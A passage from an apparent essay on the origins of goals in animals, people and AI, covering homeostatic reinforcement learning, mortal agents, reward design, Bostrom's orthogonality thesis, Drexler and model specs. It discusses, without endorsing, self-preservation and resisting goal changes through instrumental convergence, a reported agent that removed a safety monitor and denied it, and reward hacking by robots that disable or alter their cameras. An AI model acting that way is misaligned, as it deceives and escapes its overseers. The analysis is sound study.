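| 3 units of food | (12, 4) | 6.32 | −0.24 |

Three units of food are a punishment, because they take the animal from one unit below its set point for food to two units above it. Drinking too much also reduces the reward, so nine units of water earn no more than three units do. The animal should also avoid gambles, since three units of water for certain earn 2.92, while an even chance of six units or nothing earns 2.54 on average. If the animal were as hungry as it is thirsty, at (4, 4), three units of water would earn only 1.78, because its hunger would keep it far from the set points however much it drank.

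With straight-line distance, an animal that lacked only water would find the first sip no more rewarding than the last. To avoid this, Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m, with both above 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, going from six units short to five gives a reward of 36 − 25 = 11, while making up the final unit gives a reward of 1.

They then prove that an animal maximising this reward also keeps its deviations small, as long as it discounts the future. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on, the discounted total is

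(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

D₁ appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The later terms combine in the same way. The animal can't change D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the last bracket, which is the discounted sum of its future deviations.

Discounting (γ < 1) makes an animal prefer routes that keep its drive low. For example, two routes might each bring an animal's drive from 6 to zero in two steps, with γ = 0.9. One passes through a drive of 2 and gives a total reward of 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8. The other passes through 50, which might nearly kill the animal, and gives −44 + 0.9 × 50 = 1. Without discounting, both would give 6, because the animal would regain on the way back everything it lost on the way out. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount rewards. The argument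 holds only if reward is the reduction in drive, since an animal punished at every step for its distance from the set points would avoid the dangerous route without discounting.

### What the model adds to Hull

Animals often act before they need anything, which Hull's theory could not easily explain. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The rats' temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated animal learns the same thing, because early warming prevents a larger deviation later.

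Another difficulty was that food injected into a vein reduces an animal's need but doesn't reward it. In a similar experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that sent the same amount directly into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal uses taste and smell to estimate how food or water will change its internal state, and calculates its reward from that estimate before its body has absorbed anything. This also explains why animals work for saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no energy. If especially tasty food adds a fixed bonus to the reward, the simulated animal keeps eating past its set point. So even in this theory, the animal learns to seek whatever tastes as if it would meet a need, which may not be what keeps it alive.

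An animal also has to avoid deadly states it has never visited. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 animals that started 30 units from their set point and knew nothing about the consequences of their actions. Each step away brought an immediate punishment, and a long run of steps in the wrong direction was unlikely to happen by chance. Over 1,500 steps, no animal got more than 61 units from the set point. This is encouraging, but at least one animal would have died while learning if the lethal limit had been 50 units.

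The model combines a mismatch mechanism with a survival-based source of goals. The drive is a discrepancy, which explains why the animal at (9, 4) looks for water now. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the set point of 10, along with n and m, to evolution. They also suggest that the drive is equivalent to surprise in Friston's sense. If a species has evolved so that its members are rarely far from the set points, a bodily state that produces a large drive is also an improbable one. People who trace goals to prediction error and people who trace them to survival could therefore both accept the model and disagree only about which part of it to call the origin of the goal.

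Hamidi and Deacon doubt that a single number can represent every need of this kind. Suppose a day of foraging brings ten units of food and a 2 per cent risk of death, while a day in the burrow brings neither. An animal that has to keep its average risk to 1 per cent does best by foraging on half its days. But if a designer subtracts a penalty for risk from the value of the food, a day of foraging scores higher than a day in the burrow, lower, or the same, so no penalty makes foraging on half the days better than both foraging every day and never foraging. They argue that bodily needs are often limits to stay within, and that an animal safely within them has no reason to get closer to an ideal point.

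### Set points for money and moral worth

Hunger and thirst account for a small part of what people do. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn "cognitive setpoints", such as a desired level of financial security, physical health or moral worth. An action is then rewarding to the extent that it brings a person closer to these setpoints, just as water rewards a thirsty animal.

Juechems and Summerfield give the example of a student choosing a career. A standard reinforcement learner would have to search through an enormous number of possible futures for the most rewarding one. They think the student instead decides to become a lawyer first and then reduces the distance to that state. She needs to get into law school, so she needs good marks, so she stays in and studies when her friends go out. They also cite research on taxi drivers, who tend to go home once they have earned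 a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay well. A driver who wanted to earn as much as possible for his time would work longer on busy days and stop earlier on slow ones.

In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Participants weighed the number of animals in each offer against which kind they were short of, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance. The experiment suggests that people can treat a shortage of elephants much like a shortage of water when they are paid to keep the animals balanced, but it doesn't show that they form such set points unprompted.

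These set points are also harder to connect to survival. An animal that ignores its thirst dies within days, but a person who never becomes a lawyer can live to ninety. Juechems and Summerfield recognise that if reward is progress towards a goal, it is circular to say that people chose the goal for its reward. They suggest that simple needs may lead to more complex goals step by step, that people get goals from friends and advertisers, and that the choice is partly arbitrary and related to a person's sense of who they are. They admit that they do not know how people set these goals. Their proposal extends the mechanism of homeostatic learning to human ambitions, but not its explanation of where the set points come from.

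### Machines that can die

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, used the same kind of reward to train a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints. The animal had levels of two nutrients, red and blue. Each had a set point of 0, and the animal died if either level went above 1 or below −1. In the basic version, both levels fell steadily, and eating a ball of food raised the level of the matching colour by 0.1. With those settings, an animal that started at its set points and ate nothing would die after about five and a half minutes. To keep both levels steady, it had to eat a ball of each colour about every 33 seconds.

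The simulated animal learned to walk and to approach food because it could not restore its nutrients by standing still, even though it was not rewarded for either behavior. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes movement in such simulations as a side effect of controlling the body's internal state.

The 2024 experiment also tested what the simulated animals did when their only food had the wrong balance of nutrients, so that they had to eat too much of one or go short of the other. Real species handle this conflict in different ways. The simulated animals reproduced three of the known patterns when the researchers changed the metabolism and kept the reward function the same. In one version, for example, a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other. This is good evidence that two agents with the same reward function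 can acquire different goals because their bodies differ.

However, besides its internal state, the agent's reward included small penalties for tilting its body and using its motors, which helped the training. The researchers also chose the nutrients, set points and limits, and an agent that "died" began another episode. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that an agent is mortal only if it can enter states that it never recovers from, with no outside reset to bring it back.

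Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, propose an agent whose only built-in goal is to avoid death. Designers of curious agents usually build in a preference for novelty. Horibe and Yoshida expect that a "mortal agent" with a memory would become curious without one, because knowing its surroundings would help it stay alive. They describe how to build such an agent but report no experiments. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) applies the same kind of survival-based reward to a social setting. Its agent has to maintain a level of health while receiving requests in ordinary language from various partners, so it has to learn how each partner is likely to respond.

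Some agents avoid death without having survival as a goal. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe agents that try only to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. A dead agent has no future actions or states, so these agents head straight for food when their energy is low and roam freely when it is not. Someone who saw only an agent heading for food could not tell that its designers had made survival a means to variety, rather than the reverse.

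### Does caring need a perishable body?

Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that vulnerable machines will come to care about others. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines an agent as vulnerable if a decline in its condition makes it less able to look after itself. Such an agent benefits from keeping its options open, and other agents can increase or reduce those options. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that it will therefore learn to protect the partners it depends on, and may eventually treat them as part of itself.

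The cited evidence supports a narrower claim, that the mortal agents in these experiments cared about each other only after a designer connected their needs. Two agents both had to regulate their internal states to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's condition did not help. It helped only when its own drive included its partner's deviation from the set points. Suppose that giving food away raises an agent's own drive from 1 to 1.5 and lowers its partner's from 5 to 2. If reward is the reduction in drive, the gift gives the agent a reward of −0.5 when only its own drive counts and 2.5 when the two drives are added together.

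Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that reward design cannot make a conventional computer program care about anything. A digital program can run on any suitable machine, and the machine has to suppress random physical fluctuations for the program to work. In a living body, Kiefer thinks, these fluctuations are where action begins, and thinking is inseparable from the physical process that carries it out. Such "mortal computation" ends when its hardware does. He compares a digital agent to a sign made of burning letters. The fire is real but irrelevant to the message, which light bulbs could display equally well.

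Kiefer thinks this difference explains why artificial agents find ways to earn reward without doing the intended task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and nothing in its design gives it a reason not to. People sometimes do something similar with drugs, but they can also come to see the habit as a problem and retrain themselves. A living creature can change its own set points, whereas a program always has some fixed layer of code that it has no motive to change. On this view, adding homeostatic goals would not help, so the simulated animal with its red and blue nutrients would not care about its food either.

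The argument identifies a real difference between brains and digital computers, but the inference from that difference to caring is weak. An addict's brain is as perishable as anyone else's, yet she may still pursue the reward at the expense of her life. It is also unclear why physical noise should matter so much. Kiefer credits a colleague with suggesting that a first step towards the right kind of machine would be to replace a program's calculated random numbers with ones from a physical source. It is hard to see how this would bring a cleaning robot any closer to caring whether the room was clean. Kiefer also accepts that, by his standard, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, so even if he is right, a perishable body determines very little about what an agent will care about.

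### Is self-perpetuation the only real goal?

Freestone thinks that if anything deserves to be called a goal, it is self-perpetuation. On this view, anything that fails to keep itself going disappears before it can achieve much else, so the only things that last are those that put their own continuation first. The squid's camouflage and the bacterium's light will continue only if they help the squid and the bacterium persist. Some theorists of AI instead treat self-preservation as a means to other goals. They expect that an advanced system told to manage a calendar would try to stay switched on because it can't manage the calendar otherwise. Freestone reverses this order, arguing that the system will keep managing the calendar only if doing so helps it persist.

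Freestone admits that the argument is tautological, since it amounts to saying that what persists is what is good at persisting. It also treats survival, a condition for having goals, as the goal. A baker needs an oven to bake, but she doesn't bake to preserve the oven. Freestone mentions predators that eat most of their prey and then starve, and parasites so virulent that they die along with their hosts. Hunting exists because it kept earlier predators alive, but a predator about to kill the last deer in the valley is still after the deer, even though leaving it alone would better serve the predator's survival.

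Some human goals are harder to explain by survival. A hunger striker knowingly moves further from her set points every day. A man may spend ten years training to balance more spoons on his face than anybody else, though this provides no food and impresses few people. Natural selection also doesn't favour survival for its own sake. Keramati and Gutkin concede that bodily stability may only be a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young.

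Defenders of the homeostatic theory can reply that the hunger striker has other set points. If the formula gives enough weight to her moral worth, refusing food brings her closer to where she wants to be overall. But like the control theorists' higher loops, this set point needs evidence beyond the behavior it is meant to explain. Otherwise the theory could explain any behavior by adding a set point for it, such as one for spoons in the case of the spoon balancer.

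Enactivists reply that a person maintains more than a body. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which guides the water and is cut deeper by it, because each repetition of a habit makes the next one easier. They say that a single habit is rather like a parasite, but that a web of habits that support one another amounts to an identity with its own conditions for continuing. This explains the spoon balancer quite well, since after ten years his training determines when he gets up, whom he knows and how he thinks of himself, and he would lose much of that if he stopped. It explains the hunger striker less well, because her habits and identity depend on her body, and by dying she fails to maintain them too.

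Kiefer avoids the problem by denying that agency is self-preservation at all costs. He says that clinging to one structure whatever happens is what cancer does. He thinks the deeper tendency of life is towards change and free movement, so a creature can give up its own form without acting against its nature. However, this account no longer makes survival the source of the creature's goals.

The evolutionary reply seems the strongest. On this view, selection shaped people's capacities for having goals, though not every goal serves survival. A parent who dies saving several children may leave more copies of her genes than one who saves herself. Hamidi and Deacon's definition already includes reproduction, since by self-persistence they mean surviving long enough to replicate. Loyalty to a group and a wish to outdo rivals could have helped people's ancestors in the same way, even if people now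 direct them at a political movement or a set of spoons. This can explain why the hunger striker can care about something more than her life, but not why she chose this cause, which probably has more to do with her parents, her friends and what she has read.

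## Goals supplied from outside the agent

If the hunger striker took her cause from her parents, her friends and what she had read, it came from outside her. Theories of external supply explain goals in general this way. In the strongest version, an agent's goals are whatever its maker, trainer or user gave it.

The view that goals are supplied from outside the agent is most convincing for machines, because an engineer can change what she supplies and see whether the goal changes too. Suppose a program learns chess from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and comes to play for checkmate. If she swaps the two numbers and trains a fresh copy, that copy learns to get itself checkmated. Both copies have the same design, learn from prediction errors in the same way, and have no body to keep alive, so the engineer's choice of numbers explains why one plays to win and the other to lose.

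### Which goals a reward can express

The engineer needed only a few numbers to specify her goal for chess. According to the reward hypothesis, suitable numbers could express any goal at all. Hamidi and Deacon describe a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues that makes the assumptions exact. It starts from a person's preferences among possible courses of events, including gambles between them. A step-by-step reward that ranks everything as she does exists if and only if her preferences meet five conditions:

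| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, she prefers one or finds them equally good |
| Transitivity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C |
| Independence | If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble on A or C to a gamble on B or C at the same odds |
| Continuity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
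| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and before B shrinks the difference between them by the discount factor γ and has no other effect |

People's preferences don't always meet the conditions needed for a reward to match them. A judge may find a just sentence neither better nor worse than a merciful one. We could give both a score of 7, but then a slightly improved version of the just sentence would score 7.1, above the merciful one, even though the judge might still be unable to rank them. Her preferences are incomplete, so no reward matches them. The forager that must keep its average risk of death to 1 per cent breaks another condition, independence.

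The theorem takes an engineer's preferences as given and establishes when a reward can express them. It does not explain how she came to have those preferences, or guarantee that a program trained on the reward will end up with the goal the reward expresses.

### Intelligence does not choose the goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, a machine given the final goal of counting grains of sand would not necessarily abandon it for something more worthwhile, however intelligent it was.

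Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A machine can use that skill for almost any goal, such as curing a disease or counting the sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

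Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate would support the thesis, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, yet the man could be excellent at planning his week. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be a superb planner without fully understanding them.

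This is persuasive as a claim about what is possible. But it is only the claim that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goals, and it doesn't explain what does. Someone who traces goals to survival can accept it, since two equally clever animals could have different set points. Bostrom also warns that the thesis doesn't imply that goals are easy to install. An engineer who knew how to build the intelligence might still not know how to give it the goal she intended.

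An agent can develop some goals without anyone supplying them. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to stay switched on, as does the system told to manage a calendar, and also a reason to stop people from changing its goal. Certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. He objects to calling these goals "drives" because people file their tax returns for similar reasons without having a drive to do so.

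The engineer could reply that these goals derive from the one she supplied. A harder case for her is an agent that needs other agents to trust it. Bostrom suggests that such an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal and let the others verify the change. It would then have a final goal that nobody had supplied, although it adopted that goal to serve its earlier ones.

### Adopted and self-generated goals

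If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) end this chain by distinguishing goals that an agent adopts from others from goals that it generates from its own motivations. Greed, for example, is a motivation and not a goal because it doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it can lead to a specific goal, such as robbing a bank.

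The word "agent" is sometimes used broadly. In this sense, if a woman puts her computer on a table, the table becomes her agent for supporting the computer, whether or not it has a goal of its own. A robot that rivets panels onto a hull is also an agent. If it has motivations too, such as hunger and achievement, it is an autonomous agent.

An autonomous agent has motivations of different strengths, and it selects the goals that best satisfy them from a store of known goals. If recharging would reduce the riveting robot's hunger by 6 points and fixing another panel would reduce its need for achievement by 2, the robot generates the goal of recharging. If the foreman wants another panel fixed first, he has to negotiate with the robot or persuade it, whereas the woman can put her computer on the table without any negotiation.

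Luck and d'Inverno treat the motivations as innate and the store of goals as given, so the robot's designer still supplies both from outside, and the robot only chooses among the goals. But that choice matters a good deal to the foreman, because a robot with motivations of its own can turn down the goal he offers it.

### How developers supply goals to language models

Suppose a user tells an agent built on a language model to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. Her instruction supplies the immediate goal. The model has learned from its training text many things she doesn't mention, such as that people who buy plane tickets usually want to travel. Rewards in later training made it more likely to finish the booking than to chat about Lisbon. Its developer may also have written principles for it, such as a rule against deceiving people.

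OpenAI publishes principles of this kind as its Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised them around five values, listed in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes three roles: OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains the models to respect them; developers direct their applications within those boundaries; and users direct the work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and developers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the highest-level instructions can come only from the Spec. Users can explicitly override some of its other principles, and context alone can override the weakest.

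OpenAI wants its models to serve what people mean as well as what they literally ask for. This complicates the idea that users supply the goal, because a user can't supply something she never thought of. For example, a user travelling with two toddlers may ask for the cheapest flight without considering that it might land at three in the morning. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model can point this out and help her reconsider, but it should not treat its guess about what she would decide as her decision, so the goal still comes from her.

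Mowshowitz contrasts these rules of action with the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. In Luck and d'Inverno's terms, a developer who tries to give a model a character is supplying motivations and leaving the model to generate more of its goals itself.

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages, should guide the company's models from 2027, and aims to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft had not yet supplied any model with a goal,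 because Microsoft wrote it for future models.

Even a document that developers do use may not fully shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Constantin (2026) recalls in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the Spec's update, the company disclosed a case in which an OpenAI agent got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it.

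### Drexler's case that models need no drives

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to develop goals of their own, such as staying switched on. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people expect this because the only intelligences they have known evolved.

Evolution selects whole organisms. An organism that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so every surviving capacity developed in the service of survival and reproduction. AI developers select other things, including a model's parameters, architecture and training data, for good task performance. The system's own persistence isn't part of the objective. Drexler concludes that such systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. He also points out that Bostrom's argument about intermediate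 goals applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to every system that can reason about them.

He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Dairy cattle produce far more milk than their wild ancestors did, but they need people to manage them. He worries less about machines competing to survive than about machines becoming extremely good at pleasing people, at the expense of people's judgement and control over their lives.

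Drexler's title overstates his argument. He accepts that models can behave in goal-directed ways, partly because they learn from text by people who wanted to live and to get things. He also accepts that reinforcement learning, commercial pressure or a designer's choices could produce lasting goals. He thinks developers can address these risks because they depend on how people build the systems.

Drexler's argument gives a good reason not to assume that a model has an animal's drive to survive, but it is less reassuring about goals in general. A model that works for days on a piece of software has to keep returning to the same outcome and remove obstacles to it, and an interruption can be an obstacle. During the task, it may have the kind of goal that Bostrom's argument requires. The breeding comparison can also support either side. Breeders selected sheepdogs for their usefulness to shepherds,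 and a good sheepdog wants to herd so much that it will try to herd children. Drexler could answer that the dog's ancestors were hunters with drives that breeders could adapt, but human writing may give a language model comparable material.

### Why a reward need not become the goal

In a note, Drexler observes that rewards in machine learning are parameter updates, so a system trained to win a game need not want to play it often, or at all. The arithmetic of a common training method shows what he means. A robot at a fork turns left with probability e^L/(e^L + e^R), where L and R are two adjustable numbers. After each attempt, the training program changes each number θ by

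Δθ = α × r × ∂ log π/∂θ,

where r is the reward, π is the probability that the robot had given to the turn it took, and α sets the size of the steps.

Suppose L and R start at zero, α is 1, and the robot turns left and earns a reward of 1. L rises by 0.5, R falls by 0.5, and the probability of turning left rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 0.88. The training program uses the reward only to determine how far the numbers move. The robot doesn't need to sense the reward or know that rewards exist, and if the engineer stops giving rewards, the robot will go on turning left.

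Suppose the left turn leads to the exit, which has a green sign above it in every building used for training. A robot that heads for exits and a robot that heads for green signs earn the same rewards in training, even though the engineer meant to supply only one of these goals. In a new building with a green sign over a cupboard, the first robot gets out and the second goes into the cupboard.

Other methods tie a system's behaviour more closely to reward. A program that estimates the value of every move and picks the highest is choosing by predicted reward, though it will follow its old estimates until something corrects them. A language model might also work out how its trainers score its answers and aim for the score. Training would strengthen this behaviour because it would earn plenty of reward. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether a model comes to pursue the score,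 the intended task or something that merely coincided with both during training.

### Whose goal is it?

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans the scene, and fires at any area where the image's blue component passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. Perhaps the Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms.

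Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, with no effect. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things. It doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, because its program contains no instruction to do so. Adding a human-level intelligence that can't control the laser doesn't change what the robot shoots. The intelligence may conclude that it is on a holy quest against blue, and then be horrified to see itself firing at yellow.

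Alexander concludes that getting rid of blue was the department's goal, never the robot's, and that only the behaviour remained once programmers had turned the goal into code. If a goal is a state of affairs that behaviour serves to bring about or keep, he seems right that the robot's behaviour is too loosely connected to the amount of blue in the world for getting rid of blue to be its goal. Like Luck and d'Inverno's table, the robot serves somebody else's purpose.

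One reader of the essay proposed a more capable robot that represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts the effect of each shot, and chooses the action that leaves the fewest blue cells. This robot does plan towards an outcome, but the world isn't made of coloured cells, so it is unclear what the robot would want if it represented the world more accurately. Another reader pointed out that it could also reduce the blue in its grid by altering its camera. The department could complain that this was not what it meant, but the robot would have made no mistake by its own standard.

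So a supplier's purpose can fail to become the agent's goal in two ways. The agent may have no goal, as with the first robot, or a different goal that fits the same specification.

### The reward paradox

Animals present another difficulty because nobody gives them a score. A program learning the video game Ms. Pac-Man receives its points through a channel separate from the picture on the screen. Juechems and Summerfield doubt that animals have any such channel. An apple's taste and the warmth of an embrace reach the brain through the ordinary senses, and the brain has to work out what they are worth. They call this the reward paradox. In the theory, rewards come from the environment, but in nature the agent itself must produce them.

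The worth of the same thing also varies. A hamburger is worth more to a hungry person than to one who has just eaten, less to someone nervous about an exam, and perhaps nothing to a committed vegetarian. A defender of external reward could argue that hunger is part of the environment because the stomach is outside the brain's decision-making. The vegetarian's moral convictions are harder to describe that way. Juechems and Summerfield instead propose calculating reward from the distance to a person's set points, as in homeostatic learning.

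The paradox refutes the idea that value comes ready-made from the world. It doesn't show that goals originate inside the agent, because something outside a brain could have determined how the brain calculates value. Similarly, a thermostat's comparator is inside its case, but someone outside designed it.

Evolution can itself be seen as an outside supplier of goals, since genes build circuits that turn certain sensations into reward, much as an engineer writes a reward function. Juechems and Summerfield accept this account for needs such as hunger and fatigue, which the hypothalamus signals to the neurons that respond to reward. Some theorists call those neurons a "reward retina". But genes don't specify whether hamburgers are rewarding, so the vegetarian's response to them needs a further explanation.

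Hamidi and Deacon suggest one way to extend the evolutionary account. In some theories of the brain, patterns of neural activity copy themselves with variations and compete, so a kind of natural selection takes place within one lifetime. Hamidi and Deacon point out that these patterns could include reward functions. A person might then acquire standards of value that neither her genes nor a teacher had specified. This remains speculative, and something would still have to determine which patterns win.

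Evolution also differs from the Department of Homeland Security because it has no purpose that an agent could betray. A couple who use contraception prevent the reproduction for which selection favoured sexual desire, but they haven't misunderstood anyone's instructions. Selection shaped the desire without being its object, and the same is true of the engineer's rewards and the goals they shape.

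If genes, parents, books and chance meetings all count as outside suppliers, no goal could count against the theory. It becomes testable when someone names a supplier and predicts that a different choice or a different history would have produced a different goal. The chess engineer can test this in an afternoon by swapping two numbers. Breeders needed many generations to do something similar with dogs, and nobody can raise the vegetarian again with different parents and friends to see whether she would still avoid meat.

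## Does a mismatch create a goal or presuppose one?

A woman is waiting in a restaurant for a friend who promised to come at seven. At half past, he still hasn't arrived, so she goes outside and phones him. On a mismatch theory, she phones because of the gap between what she expected and what she sees. Critics reply that his absence bothers only someone who already wants him there. The waiter has read the booking and also expected two guests. He has the friend's number too, but he takes away the second menu and doesn't phone.

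### Four ways to close a gap

By phoning, the woman tries to change the world. She could instead revise her expectation and conclude that her friend has forgotten. She could lower her reference state, an evening in his company, and settle for a good meal and the book in her bag. Or she could change what she perceives by moving to the bar, where she can't see the chair, and not looking at the time.

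These responses affect her prediction error and her discrepancy differently:

| What she does | Prediction error | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gets him to come | Ends when he arrives | Ends when he arrives |
| Concludes that he has forgotten | Ends | Remains, because she still wants to see him |
| Settles for a meal alone | Remains, because she can't explain his absence | Ends |
| Moves to the bar | Remains, but she notices it less | Remains, but she notices it less |

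The gap doesn't determine which of these she will do. Turning a thermostat's dial down to the room's temperature would close the gap just as heating the room would. The heater comes on because an electrician wired the thermostat to change the room's temperature and not the dial setting.

Whether the woman calls her friend depends partly on things other than what she wants, such as whether her phone works. But the waiter could have called and didn't, and the obvious explanation is that he had no wish to see her friend.

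Whatever decides which side of a mismatch changes need not be another goal, since in a thermostat it is only a wire. But a standard is a goal partly because the agent responds to a shortfall by acting rather than by dropping the standard. A mismatch therefore pushes an agent towards something only if the agent is already disposed to keep one side of the comparison fixed and change the other. In this sense, the critics are right that a mismatch presupposes a goal.

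### Can confidence decide?

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that precision determines whether an agent acts on an error or revises its prediction, and that precision depends on how confident the agent is that its actions can bring about what it expects. In their example, a child who sees herself as a maths whiz discovers that she isn't very good at maths. She revises the expectation, and what had worked as a goal becomes an ordinary belief. On their view, agents also learn from experience when to act and when to revise.

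This explains why people stop phoning friends who never answer. But the woman may be just as confident that her dull cousin, who lives next door and is free every evening, would come over if she called, and she doesn't call him. Her confidence is about what she can get, which is different from what she wants.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, make a similar objection to the "optimistic" predictions that are supposed to get an agent out of the dark room. A prediction is optimistic if it forecasts what the agent wants. For most people, it is optimistic to predict a feast with friends, but for an ascetic it would be optimistic to predict a day of solitary meditation. Anyone who uses optimism to explain action therefore assumes the desires that the theory was meant to replace.

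Their other objection concerns predictions that people hope are false. Someone going out may predict from experience that she will drink too much, so she brings less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If confident predictions were self-fulfilling, this one should make her drink more.

Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that only precise predictions about the body's own position directly produce movement. A forecast about the whole evening therefore need not move the drinker's arm. But her plan to bring less cash is also about the evening, and it does lead to movement. The original question remains, because something has to determine which of her predictions about tonight turn into predictions about her arm.

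Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, identify a problem with using precision to turn predictions into desires. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so a prediction that works as a desire can't also serve as a belief that responds to evidence. Yet people reaching for an object correct the movement midway if something disturbs their hand, so they must register where the hand is while aiming for where it should be. The paper also cites research on addiction, in which people feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding.

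The objection about reaching is weaker against a theory with several levels, because one level could track the hand while another represented the target. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels might not separate belief from desire, but maintain that at least one must.

### Klein's argument and Clark's reply

The philosopher Colin Klein argued in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) that no setting of the weights will do everything the theory needs. Suppose a man drinks because he predicts that he drinks water when he is thirsty. Whenever he is thirsty and has no glass in his hand, the evidence contradicts this prediction. He could remove the error by giving up the prediction, so it can make him drink only if it resists revision. If he then learns that the water is contaminated, he ought to revise the prediction, or it will lead him to drink something harmful. The prediction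 therefore has to resist evidence to produce action, but he can't learn what is worth doing unless it also responds to evidence.

He could have a special rule for contaminated water. But as Junker and colleagues explain, this can't be the ordinary Bayesian rule for learning from evidence, because a long afternoon of thirst without a drink would then also count against the prediction. He would need a list of exceptions, such as contaminated water, somebody else's water, and water he mustn't drink before an operation. A creature is unlikely to come with a list long enough for every situation it might meet. If desires are separate from beliefs, the man needs no list, because he can keep his other beliefs and come to prefer bottled drinks to tap water.

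Andy Clark replies that desires are predictions too, but of differing precision and timescale. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), he describes them as webs of prior beliefs, some of which can bring about action. Predictions can therefore resist evidence to different degrees. The man's prediction that he will stay healthy covers years and hardly changes. His prediction that he will drink from this tap covers the next minute, and it can lose its precision as soon as he connects the tap with illness. He then needs no separate exception for contamination, because drinking would conflict with the prediction that he will stay healthy.

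This seems a good answer to the example, in which the man changes his means and keeps his end, but it works less well when the end changes. A woman looking forward to her first oyster may find after one bite that she never wants another. She can now predict the taste of oysters much more precisely, but she wants them less. Clark could say that a different prediction, that she will eat oysters, has lost its precision. But that prediction lost precision because the oyster tasted bad, so precision now reflects how good an outcome is as well as how reliable a forecast is.

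Even in the contaminated water example, the reply relies on a prediction of staying healthy that remains fixed while the lower prediction changes. If a still higher prediction keeps it fixed, we must then ask what keeps that higher prediction fixed.

### What sets the highest reference state?

The woman in the restaurant wants her friend to arrive because she wants to spend the evening with him, and she wants that because she wants to keep the friendship. If every reference state came from a higher one, this chain would never end. So if it does end, something else must have set the highest reference state.

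Inherited set points end the chain most clearly, because natural selection fixed them and has no reference states of its own. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* proposes something similar for predictive brains. It calls certain predictions in the hierarchy "first priors" and argues that agents use them to make sense of their surroundings through feeling, which affects how reliable they consider other predictions.

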